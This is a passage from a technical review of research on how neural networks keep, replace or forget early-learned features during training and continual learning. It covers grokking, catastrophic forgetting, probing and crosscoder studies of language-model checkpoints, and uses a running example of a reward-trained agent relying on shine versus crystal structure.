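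The later mechanism, function-vector heads, also contributed most to accuracy in the finished models. Removing these heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, provided the strongest function-vector heads were kept. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn, although their experiments don't establish this.

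However, the early mechanism, induction heads, still helped these models use a long context to predict text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of a long context more than removing function-vector heads did. A later mechanism can therefore replace an earlier one for one task but not for another.

Evidence for full grokking at this scale is weaker. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that sends each input through a selection of specialised subnetworks. For groups of related training texts, the loss levelled off well before performance improved on similar test questions, and the timing varied between groups. Meanwhile, the model began sending different texts along more similar routes. This shows that the model reorganised internally while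 its loss stayed steady, as Nanda and colleagues' network did. But the model was trained on most texts only about once, and the study didn't identify a memorising circuit or show that one disappeared.

Prakash and Martin report that OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters have the same unusual weight patterns that accompanied the collapse in the small networks they studied. Those patterns don't show that either model has lost a solution it once used. There is good evidence that language models can partly displace one mechanism with another that grows from the same attention heads, but not yet that they discard a whole early solution as small networks do.

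### Do these conditions hold in reward training?

In these cases, a later solution replaced an early one when it produced the same or better outputs with smaller weights, slightly lower loss, or less of the network's capacity, and when some part of training kept acting on that difference for long enough. In Turner's mazes, shine and crystal structure produce equal outputs, since both lead to the diamond. It is much less clear whether crystal structure would also have one of these advantages over shine.

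Memorisation needs larger weights with every added example, but an early feature used for reward is usually a general rule already. Recognising shine takes the same weights whether the agent has met a hundred diamonds or a million, and probably smaller ones than recognising the angles between facets. If shine never misleads the agent, weight decay might preserve it. If training includes cut glass, and the agent treats each piece as a separate exception to the shine rule, the weights must grow with every new piece. By Varma and colleagues' reasoning, once there were enough exceptions, recognising crystal structure would take smaller weights than recognising shine and memorising the exceptions.

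Self-supervised learning could also favor crystal structure over shine. If the network already maintains crystal structure because it helps with prediction, reward only has to support the link from that feature to action. Once prediction no longer needed shine, reward would have to support both shine and its link to action. Weight decay would then work against shine, the early feature, in the same situation where Lang's explanation relies on reward to preserve it.

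The pressure on weights varies between training methods. Lyle and colleagues trained agents without weight decay in one part of their Atari experiments. The two-feature model suggests that, without weight decay, a confident agent's weights keep growing under policy gradient. Larger weights reduce the effective learning rate, which makes existing features harder to overwrite. The rounding problem that Prieto and colleagues found could also affect such an agent, because a policy-gradient update contains the factor 1 − *p*, which becomes exactly zero when the computer rounds *p* to 1. Both effects would preserve the early feature by slowing or stopping learning.

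Lyle and colleagues tested whether larger relative updates help agents overwrite what they learned early. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate while two kinds of agent learned Atari games. When the agents made many updates for each new piece of experience, cycling the rate improved scores in several games but made learning unstable in others. Cycling it only during the first 40 million frames, then holding it constant, gave more consistent gains. The researchers expected the higher rates to overwrite misleading correlations, but they measured scores in these experiments, so the results don't show which features the agents lost.

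Replacement also takes a long time on fixed data. In Nanda and colleagues' network, which trained on the same pairs throughout, cleanup ended ten times as far into training as memorisation did. But a skilled agent may settle into a narrow set of situations. Ungrokking shows that narrower data can reverse a replacement, even when the better solution still gets every answer right. An agent that stopped meeting cut glass could gradually go back to relying on shine if shine were easier to use.

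The shared parts in Singh and colleagues' 2025 model suggest that reward could also preserve part of a mechanism without preserving the original concept. The heads that copied labels stayed in use throughout, but the first layer changed how they selected a label. Similarly, an agent's readout could keep turning one internal direction into approach, and keep receiving credit for it, while earlier layers came to activate that direction in response to crystal structure instead of shine. Ablating the direction would show that it was still in use, but only a test with cut glass, which shines but has no crystal structure, would show that the agent now responded to something else.

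## What learning new tasks does to old features

The networks in the last section kept training on one task while a new solution displaced an old one. Much more research covers networks that switch to a different task. Their performance on the first task usually drops sharply, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning researchers, who study this effect, have measured in detail what happens to features a network no longer needs.

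### Why a second task damages the first

Training on a second task changes the weights to reduce errors on that task alone. If answers to the first task depend on the same weights, those answers change too, and no error from the first task corrects them. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked out the size of the change for a simple case in which only the readout is still learning. One training step changes the output for an old input *x* by

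Δ*f*(*x*) = −*η* Σ Θ(*x*, *x*′) *e*(*x*′),

where the sum runs over the new task's examples *x*′. The term *e*(*x*′) is the error signal on each new example. Θ(*x*, *x*′) is the overlap between the two inputs, found by multiplying the strengths of each feature on both inputs and adding the results. An old answer therefore changes only if old and new inputs share active features. If an agent that approaches shiny diamonds later learns to walk past shiny tins, each lesson about tins also lowers its score for diamonds.

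A network can get worse at an old task and still have the features it used for that task. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network whose features swap places just before the readout. Its performance would collapse, but all the information would still be there for a new readout to use. Researchers therefore measure forgetting both by the network's own answers and by training a new probe on the old task's data.

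### Probes find less forgetting than outputs do

Davari and colleagues split the 100 classes of small photographs in CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. They trained a network on each task in turn, with a separate readout for each task and shared layers below. After the last task, the network's accuracy on the first had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a new probe reached 64.8%. In a network four times as wide, the probe reached 70.5%, although the network's own accuracy was hardly better, at 21.2%.

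Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, investigated why the original readouts fail. They trained a network on ten tasks in turn, then rotated, shifted and rescaled its activations to match their earlier positions as closely as possible. This restored about half of the accuracy that a new readout could recover. The activations had thus partly moved together and partly changed their arrangement, but a linear readout could still extract most of the information.

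A feature can remain decodable even after deliberate attempts to remove it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested methods for making an image classifier forget one class of pictures. Several methods reduced accuracy on that class to zero, but a probe could still recognise the class well from the classifier's activations.

### How much of this is only shared knowledge

A probe can also succeed because of what a network learned from other tasks. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argued that this explains most of the apparent robustness of features. They trained networks on 19 tasks in turn, each with five classes of images, and measured forgetting relative to what the network had gained from a task:

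relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it).

If a probe scores 60% before the network trains on a task, 80% just after and 62% later, it has lost 90% of its gain. That is a drop of only 18 points, compared with 60 points for an output that falls from 80% to the 20% expected from guessing. Measured as a share of the gain, forgetting was about as severe in the features as in the outputs, except on the first few tasks.

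To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained other networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after a network trained on a task, a probe for that task scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher on that network than on the one that had skipped the task. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Nearly everything that seemed to survive from a task could therefore also be learned from the other tasks.

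Anthes and colleagues had considered this possibility. They found that a probe's accuracy on a task stayed higher than it had been just before the network learned that task, and concluded that the network had retained something specific to it. But the extra accuracy could have come from learning later tasks. Hess and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compared a network that learned the task with one that skipped it, which rules out this explanation. Their comparison still can't show whether a shared feature is the original, kept by continued use, or a version the network relearned.

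The lost features would have been useful later. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task, gave a probe the features from all the copies at once, and tested it on a task that none of the copies had seen. Excluding gains from the first task, accuracy rose by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for a single network trained in the usual way.

### Old examples and weight decay

Replay, which mixes a few stored examples from old tasks into later training, preserves features much more easily than it preserves answers. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found that a probe could still separate the old classes when only a small number of examples were stored. The network's own readout needed far more examples, and it matched the probe only when training included nearly all the old data. Networks that started from pretrained weights lost almost none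 of their features, even with very little replay.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also analysed what happens without replay. Late in training on a new task, updates affect only the directions in activation space that the new classes occupy. The remaining signal from old classes lies in other directions, where it stays frozen unless there is weight decay. With a learning rate *η* and a decay coefficient *λ*, the average signal after *t* further steps is

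(1 − *ηλ*)ᵗ

of its original size. For a learning rate of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.0005, it halves about every 14,000 steps. An unused feature could therefore remain decodable for a long time and then gradually vanish. Weight decay also has the opposite effect, however, because it limits the growth of the new classes' activations, which would otherwise add noise and make the old classes harder to separate.

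### How training damages a single feature

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting at the level of individual features. They treat a feature as an arrow in activation space whose length is how strongly the network represents it. Further training can turn the arrow or change its length. If the arrow turns towards another feature's arrow, the two features overlap more and become harder to tell apart. If it shrinks, the feature fades and overlapping features interfere with it more. Later layers can't fully undo either kind of damage. The arrow can also move without becoming less distinct, so that the old readout no longer lines up with it. Adjusting the readout can repair this problem, called readout misalignment.

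They measure how distinct a feature is by its allocated capacity. If *φᵢ* is the arrow for feature *i*, the capacity is

*Cᵢ* = (*φᵢ* · *φᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*φᵢ* · *φⱼ*)²,

where the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. Suppose the arrows for shine and crystal structure both have length 1 and meet at an angle of 60 degrees. Shine then has a capacity of 0.8, which falls to 0.5 if its arrow shrinks to half its length. If the arrows were at right angles, shrinking would have no effect on capacity until shine vanished altogether.

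Their toy model adds up the active features' arrows and applies a readout *w* to the total. While it learns a second task by squared error, each arrow changes on average by

Δ*φᵢ* = −*η* (Σⱼ *γⱼ Sᵢⱼ* − *βᵢ*) *w*.

Here *γⱼ* is how strongly the new readout responds to feature *j*, *Sᵢⱼ* is the average product of the strengths of features *i* and *j*, and *βᵢ* measures how well feature *i* predicts the new task's target. The bracket is the average product of the feature's strength and the model's error, so an arrow moves only if its feature is active when the model makes errors. A feature that never occurs in the new task stays where it is, unless weight decay shrinks it. One that occurs but predicts nothing is at greater risk, because training pushes it away from the new readout and does nothing to maintain its old position.

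Masip and colleagues tested this with 80 features in a 20-dimensional space and five tasks in turn. Tasks with no features in common caused almost no forgetting. When all the tasks involved the same features, the result depended on how they used them:

| How later tasks use the shared features | Average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks | Average loss with a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| For the same purpose | 21% | Almost none |
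| For the opposite purpose | 33% | 16% |

The loss was greatest, at 36%, when the features were irrelevant to the later tasks. When the later tasks used the features for the same purpose, repeated use lengthened the feature vectors, so the old readouts responded too strongly to features that were otherwise intact. When the later tasks used them for a conflicting purpose, the vectors also grew, but they shifted in ways that mixed features the old tasks needed to keep apart.

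Adding layers made the damage much worse. In deeper models, shared features lost most of their capacity, and there was some forgetting even when the tasks had no features in common. Masip and colleagues suggest that this happens because every layer helps produce a feature's vector. Any one layer can weaken the vector, but all the layers must change together to keep its direction.

### Following features through a vision transformer

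The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to follow them. They trained a small vision transformer on five tasks, each with two classes of photographs, and fitted the crosscoder to copies of the model saved after each task. For each task, they tracked the five features that contributed most to the model's answers.

As the network learned more tasks, these features barely overlapped more than before, but their arrows generally became shorter. Masip and colleagues then built new readouts that pointed along the features' current directions and gave each feature its original importance. This should have restored the lost accuracy if misalignment was the main problem, but it did so only for the first task, whose features the second task shared, and barely helped the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting. They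 had trained the network without weight decay, so the updates for the new tasks must have caused the fading.

Many of the important features from the first task, telling dogs from trucks, seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass. They kept responding to the same things throughout the later tasks, although their usefulness for the answers changed. This resembles a shine feature that loses its role but still tracks shininess. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one small network and a crosscoder with only 192 entries. The researchers also calculated the new readouts instead of training them, so a trained probe might have recovered more. In a repeat of the test with a single readout for all the classes, the features faded less and overlapped more.

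### Which layers reuse their features

Features in the lower layers are easier to reuse because many tasks need the same edges and textures. Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lower layers of image classifiers after one task and trained only the rest on a second, which hardly reduced accuracy on the second task. When they trained networks without freezing any layers, pictures from the first task ended up producing upper-layer activations in much the same directions as pictures from the second. They described this as erasure of the first task's subspace.

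Davari and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with probes and found a much smaller loss. In the last block of the network, the activations' similarity to their earlier state was only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a probe's accuracy on the first task fell by 5.7 percentage points, while the network's accuracy fell by more than 20. A layer's features can therefore change drastically without losing most of their information. In the two lowest blocks, the probe's accuracy rose slightly.

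### Does forgetting peak at intermediate similarity?

The equation for Δ*f*(*x*) suggests that two very different tasks should interfere little, because they activate few of the same features. Two nearly identical tasks should also interfere little, because they have the same answers. Tasks in between share features but use them differently, so they should interfere most. To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues replaced the second task's pictures with blends of pictures from both tasks. Forgetting was worst when the first task's pictures made up about 10% to 20% of the blend. Forgetting has a similar peak in the toy model of Masip and colleagues.

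In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed that the peak depends on a network's initial weights. They analysed a network with two hidden neurons whose first task required only one. Some initial weights led the network to specialise, using one neuron for the task and leaving the other free. The network could then use the free neuron for a very different second task, but on a moderately similar task it tended to reuse the first neuron and overwrite it, which produced the peak.

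With other initial weights, both neurons shared the first task, leaving neither spare. Forgetting then decreased as the tasks became more similar. It could follow the same pattern in a specialised network if the second task's readout began with large, uneven weights. Jarvis and colleagues found qualitatively similar behaviour on a task built from handwritten digits.

Initial weights could therefore affect whether the network keeps its shine feature when it learns crystal structure. If crystal structure develops in spare neurons, as the better feature did in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the neurons for shine can remain intact. If the network adapts the shine neurons instead, it may overwrite shine or make it part of the new feature. Knowing how similar the two features are wouldn't be enough to predict which happens.

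### Faster relearning as a sign of hidden traces

If a network relearns something faster than it could learn it from scratch, it must have retained a trace of it. Psychologists call this effect savings, and it can reveal traces that performance tests miss. For example, some people adopted from abroad as children have no memory of their first language but relearn its sounds unusually quickly.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this in speech recognition models with 109 million parameters. They trained models on German, switched them to French, and measured how much German remained by connecting the models' audio-processing layers to a decoder trained on German. Within 4,000 updates, the decoder's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a word had fallen to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% it scored on shuffled inputs, so the models had effectively lost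 their German.

When retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than models that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English before French. Most of the advantage therefore came from German itself and not from having learned an earlier language. The traces of German were mainly in the lowest four of the 12 audio-processing layers. Replacing those layers with ones from a model that had never been trained on German reduced the advantage more than replacing higher layers did.

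The traces lasted, as the low-level activations stopped diverging from those of a German model after about 15,000 updates in French. The learning rate didn't fall late in training, so the traces didn't last just because learning had slowed. More initial training in German didn't always leave stronger traces. They were strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 initial updates and slightly weaker after 8,400, although one of the four language pairs showed no such decline.

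A saving of 14% still leaves most of the relearning to do, whereas an intact but unused shine feature would come back much faster. A small saving would suggest that training had kept some components of shine, such as detectors for bright edges, but taken apart the feature built from them.

### When a network can't build new features

An early feature may also stay in use because the network has lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things, as can happen to agents with a primacy bias. In gradient starvation, by contrast, the network could still learn a better feature but gets little training signal to do so.

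*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) describes one way a model can lose plasticity. Error signals reach the earlier layers through the readout. Training on one task can strengthen the readout along the directions that task uses and weaken it along others. If a later task needs the weakened directions, its errors produce only small changes in the earlier layers. In the shine example, the signal for improving the crystal feature is proportional to its readout weight *b*, so when *b* is close to zero, even a large error barely trains the layers that compute crystal structure. The paper proves that this can happen when training limits the overall size of the readout and the two tasks use sufficiently different directions.

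An experimenter could distinguish starvation from lost plasticity by covering the diamonds in a dull coating that leaves their facets visible. Relying on shine would no longer produce the right action, so the training signal would return. A starved agent should then learn to use crystal structure about as quickly as a new agent, while one that had lost plasticity would learn more slowly, if at all.

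A network can also fail to learn a better feature without forgetting anything or losing plasticity. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones in clean pictures, then small digits from large ones in noisy pictures. They tested whether its features could be used to tell odd from even in noisy pictures. A probe with access to copies of the network saved from both stages did worse than a probe on a network trained on both tasks together. They suggest that a network trained in stages learns a shortcut for each stage, and that nothing in its training pushes it to learn features that would work for both. An agent that met diamonds in one stage of training and cut glass in another might similarly learn a separate rule for each stage instead of learning to recognise crystal structure.

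### How far a new task resembles a better feature

These experiments probably exaggerate how much of an early reward feature would be lost when a model learns a better one, because most of them stop training on the old data. An agent that learns to recognise crystal structure still encounters shiny diamonds, which is like replaying all its old examples. If its shine feature changed in a way that made it miss diamonds while its readout still depended on shine, the lost reward would provide a signal to correct the change.

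A new task also begins with many mistakes, whereas a better feature can arrive when the agent already does almost everything right. In the toy model of Masip and colleagues, the arrows move only in response to errors, so shine would hardly move if it always agreed with reward. Self-supervised learning could still change it.

The comparison is closer when the agent's surroundings change along with its features. Suppose the developers move the agent to a room where most shiny objects are glass and shine no longer predicts reward. The shine feature would then be active but uninformative, which was the most damaging condition in the toy model. In a room with no shiny objects, the feature would receive no direct updates, but weight decay or changes to the layers below could still weaken it.

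All of these networks learned from labelled examples or by predicting their data, not from reward. Comparison with a network that skipped one task would still be useful for studying agents. Researchers could train two agents in the same way, except that only one is rewarded early on for approaching shiny things. If a probe later detects shininess equally well in both, finding it in the rewarded agent is not evidence that the reward preserved it.

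## Features followed through the pretraining of language models

Throughout pretraining, a language model does one task, predicting the next word, on the same kinds of text. This makes it more like an agent that keeps encountering shiny diamonds than a network that moves on to a new task. If the model first chooses verbs by a crude clue and later learns a better one, it still sees sentences in which the crude clue worked. Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so researchers can look for the crude clue at every stage.

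### Scoring one feature at several checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues fitted crosscoders to checkpoints of three openly available language models, the roughly billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Each crosscoder used 16,384 features to describe the activations of a middle layer. The researchers then measured how much each feature helped the model make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The octopi", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

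Let *m* be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the amount by which *m* rises when the feature's activation is set to zero. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint *c* divides the size of this effect by the total over all the checkpoints compared:

RelIE(*c*) = |IE(*c*)| / Σ |IE(*c*′)|.

If removing a feature raises *m* by 0.6 at the first of three checkpoints and by 0.2 at the other two, its scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The scores would be the same if every effect were ten times smaller, so they show when a feature mattered most but not how much. They also leave out the sign of the effect, so a feature that favoured the right verb early in training and the wrong one later could score equally at both checkpoints.

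Removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. To check the method, they removed the most important features and compared the resulting ranking with the one given by the relative indirect effect. The average rank correlation was about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. An older score, which compares only how strongly each checkpoint represents a feature, had correlations of 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. How strongly a model represents a feature is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the model uses it.

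### From word endings to grammatical categories

Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then stayed about level until training ended at 286 billion tokens. The features behind the answers kept changing, as these scores from one crosscoder show:

| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
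|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The "-ists" feature and the feature for people are the pair here most like shine and crystal structure. A word such as "capitalists" takes a plural verb, and a model could learn this from the ending alone. The feature for people responds to plural nouns that refer to people, so it covers many of the same words and also "students" and "bloggers". This wider feature had become important by 4 billion tokens, when the "-ists" feature still had about nine tenths of its earlier effect. By the end of training, the "-ists" feature had about a third of the effect it had at 1 billion tokens. It stayed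 in use but lost influence, much as shine does in the two-feature model under cross-entropy. But the scores don't show that the wider feature caused the decline, since other features were changing too.

OLMo showed a similar shift over 3 trillion tokens, although more of its simple detectors lasted, including some for line breaks. In BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, features for a single language were replaced by shared ones. A detector of English main verbs scored 0.78 at 6 billion tokens, 0.14 at 55 billion and 0.07 at 341 billion. By the last checkpoint, the languages written in Latin script shared more of their most important features.

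Early features may have become part of later ones here, but we can't tell from the scores alone, because a shared feature might grow out of several narrow ones or form separately and compete with them. Not every narrow feature was replaced. A detector of the English word "that" scored 0.35, 0.41 and 0.24 and was still contributing at the end, as was a multilingual detector of words such as "that", "who" and "que", which stayed at about a third throughout.

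### The "man" feature

One Pythia feature that responds to the word "man" scored 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. Its effect on verb agreement fell to about a fiftieth of its earlier size by the middle checkpoint, then returned to nearly nine tenths of that size by the end. A feature for "woman" showed a smaller fall and recovery, with scores of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at the same checkpoints, and one for line breaks scored 0.52, 0.03 and 0.45.

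At 4 billion tokens, the model may still have represented "man" without using it for agreement, or training may have largely erased the feature and later rebuilt it. Other features could also have provided the same information at that checkpoint, so that removing "man" made little difference. Probing for "man" at checkpoints between 1 and 286 billion tokens could help show whether the feature was erased or just unused, but the study compared only a few checkpoints and did not run such a test.

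The loss is better supported than the recovery. When the researchers fitted another crosscoder to only the 1-billion and 4-billion checkpoints, a feature for words beginning with "man" again had most of its effect at the earlier checkpoint, and its score for the later one was 0.10. When they fitted one to the 4-billion and 286-billion checkpoints, none of its most important features was labelled as a "man" detector. Features that mattered at the first and last checkpoints but not in between were also rare, and generally harder to interpret than the rest.

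Even so, the example shows that a feature with a low score halfway through training may not be permanently lost. A researcher who had stopped at 4 billion tokens would have concluded that the model had outgrown the "man" feature.

### About fifty features that persist

*Features have life history. And we should care* looked for features that last. The researchers trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers of two smaller Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, at seven checkpoints. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by comparing which tokens activated them. A feature counted as persistent if it was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start of training. The smaller model had 51 persistent features and the larger one had 49.

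Most of the persistent features formed early, with 73% of the smaller model's and 59% of the larger model's present by step 1,000 of 143,000. To test whether the models used these features, the researchers removed all of them at once from all four layers. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of other features, some equally broad in the feature hierarchy but not persistent, and some narrow. The table gives the resulting rise in the model's loss in nats, the unit of cross-entropy. A rise of 0.90 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 41% of the probability it gave before.

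| Features removed | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the smaller model, the difference between persistent and non-persistent features is uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). The larger model's intervals are clearly separate. However, the narrow features in that model mattered more than the broad features that had not persisted, so breadth alone doesn't explain how much a feature matters.

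A more serious qualification is that, in the smaller model, the loss depended mainly on persistent features that were hard to interpret. There were 19 of these among the 51, and they responded mostly to artefacts of text encoding, such as fragments of Chinese characters or the symbol a computer displays when it can't decode a character. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32, which had recognisable meanings such as causation or the opening of a sentence, raised it by only 0.001. A concept like shine has more in common with those 32. The model might have compensated for their absence, or they might matter only for rare kinds of text.

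### Stable meaning, moving direction

By step 1,000, the inputs that activated the persistent features were largely settled, but the features' directions in activation space were still close to random relative to their final directions. To measure how much the later movement mattered, the researchers took the finished models and returned each persistent feature to its step-1,000 direction. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing the features altogether. The later layers had evidently come to depend on the new directions.

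What activates these features is stable partly because the method could count a feature as persistent only if its activations at neighbouring checkpoints were similar. The movement of the features' directions does not depend on that criterion, and other studies have also found it. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that directions settle only late in training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and then rotated more slowly.

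### Why broad features outlast narrow ones

Bayazit and colleagues describe features that replace one another, while *Features have life history* describes a lasting core. These findings conflict much less if broad features tend to last and narrow ones don't. In the smaller Pythia model, 43% of the broadest features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. In the larger model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. The "-ans" and "-ists" detectors that Bayazit and colleagues saw fading are narrow, since few tokens activate them.

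The timing is also consistent with this. Pythia trains on 286 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, so step 1,000 comes at about 2 billion tokens, between the first two checkpoints in the table of word endings. Many of the changes between those checkpoints would therefore have happened before the lasting core had settled.

But a broad feature isn't necessarily abstract. A feature for broken characters can be active on many tokens without representing anything a person would call a concept. A preposition detector is broad and grammatical, but it became important to verb agreement only late in training. The two studies also measured different things, and a feature can affect the model's overall loss without affecting its choice between "have" and "has".

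The survival rates probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers counted a feature as alive only if it was active on at least 0.5% of 20,000 sampled tokens. In the finished larger model, half of the narrow features were active on 0.9% or less, so a modest decline in activity could cause a narrow feature to be counted as dead. The rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of persistent features. The smaller model had 3,198 active features at step 1,000. A quarter of these is about 800, and a 43% survival rate would leave more than 340. Yet only 37 persistent features were stable at every checkpoint after the start. The paper elsewhere describes its persistent features as the top level of the hierarchy, and this extra requirement may explain some of the gap.

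Ge and colleagues found more widespread persistence. Most features that emerged during training lasted for over 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Because 21 of those checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never disappeared would last for 66%, so most features lasted nearly as long as they could have. They measured how strongly the model represented each feature, though, and a feature's role could change while it lasted.

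In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to find the end of "near the desk" before choosing a verb that agrees with "teachers". Ge and colleagues found two features in the smaller model that marked the end of such phrases, one more accurately than the other, and a third that marked the phrases themselves along with compound subjects. Each of the three contributed most to the right answer at a different point in training. So one feature can overtake another that does a similar job. The overtaken feature may still have some influence, and Ge and colleagues don't report whether the less accurate feature eventually fell out of use.

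### Information that the output doesn't follow

A language model first predicts words roughly by how common they are, then learns to use context. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) traced this change in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Predictions came closest to word frequencies at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, then moved away from them. A probe could still recover word frequency from the activations long afterwards.

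This looks like a feature that remains decodable after it no longer serves a purpose, but there are two reasons for doubt. The probe apparently measured how common the current word is, whereas the predictions concern the next word. Word frequency is also always useful for prediction, so later mechanisms may well have used it.

Wang and colleagues also measured whether the loss was still sensitive to a concept. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and calculated what share of its squared length, *π*, lay in the *k* directions that a probe used for the concept. In a space of *d* dimensions, *k* random directions would on average capture a share of *k*/*d*. Their score, concept energy, is

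log₂(*π* / (*k*/*d*))

for the real concept minus the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. A score of 1 means that the gradient is concentrated twice as much on the concept's directions as on those of the random-label probe, relative to chance. In about 45% of the layers and concepts they followed, this score had more than one peak, and it sometimes rose again after the probe's accuracy had levelled off. They suggest that some concepts may need continual reinforcement. If so, prediction could supply the kind of renewal that Turner attributed to reward. The measure doesn't show that a model uses a concept, however, as Wang and colleagues themselves point out.

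A model can also represent information before its output uses it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the weights that turn a language model's last activations into scores for each possible next token. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Applying the weights from other intermediate checkpoints to the same activations did no better.

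In small models trained with readouts that learned at different speeds, a slower readout meant a larger early gap between what a probe could decode and what showed in the model's answers. The gap had closed by step 1,024 in most models, and by step 2,048 in the one whose readout learned at a quarter of the normal rate. The readout catches up here because wrong predictions keep correcting it. In an agent trained by reward, gradient starvation could make the delay much longer.

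In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven language models into components and looked for small sets that would preserve each model's predictions. About 6.6% of the components were enough to keep accuracy within a percentage point of the original, although the simplified activations missed nearly all the variation in the real ones. Reproducing the real activations took 73% of the components. Most of what a layer contains was therefore unnecessary for these predictions, though the model may still have used it.

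### How tracking can mistake change for loss

All of these studies depend on deciding when a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at another. *Features have life history* matched two features if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5, so one might account for only a quarter of the variation in the other. In a chain of such matches, A can correlate with B at 0.5 and B with C at 0.5 while A and C are not correlated at all. The persistent features did not have this problem, since their early activations also resembled their final ones directly.

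A strict threshold creates the opposite error when features split. Suppose a feature is active on 2% of tokens and later splits into two features, each covering half of those tokens. If every feature is either on or off, each half has a correlation of 0.70 with the original, and one-to-one matching treats one half as the survivor and the other as new. If the original splits into four equal parts, each correlation is just under 0.50, and the method records one death and four births although the model has lost no information. The same arithmetic applies in reverse when features merge, so four single-language detectors that combined into one shared detector would be counted as four deaths.

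He and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn partly different features, so some features may seem to appear or disappear because of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In *Features have life history*, repeating the analysis with other starting points changed the number of persistent features by no more than 12%. This supports the count, but not necessarily the identification of each persistent feature.

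A crosscoder avoids matching separate dictionaries, but it assumes that each feature responds to the same inputs at every checkpoint and that only its direction and strength can differ. If an agent's "approach" direction came to respond to crystal structure instead of shine, a crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and another appearing, even though the readout was still using the same direction. The crosscoder's penalty for using many features also pushes weak ones towards zero, which can make a fading feature look absent. It may also describe some checkpoints less completely than others. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion, so their crosscoder missed more of what the finished model was using.

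Including the start of training can greatly change the results. He et al. fitted a dictionary to the readout weights of 32 Pythia checkpoints and classed 24% of its features as decaying early. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%. Most of the decaying features apparently belonged to the random starting weights or the first moments of training. Ge et al. likewise found features that existed before training and slowly faded. The loss of such features is weak evidence of what happens to a feature that the model learned because it was useful.

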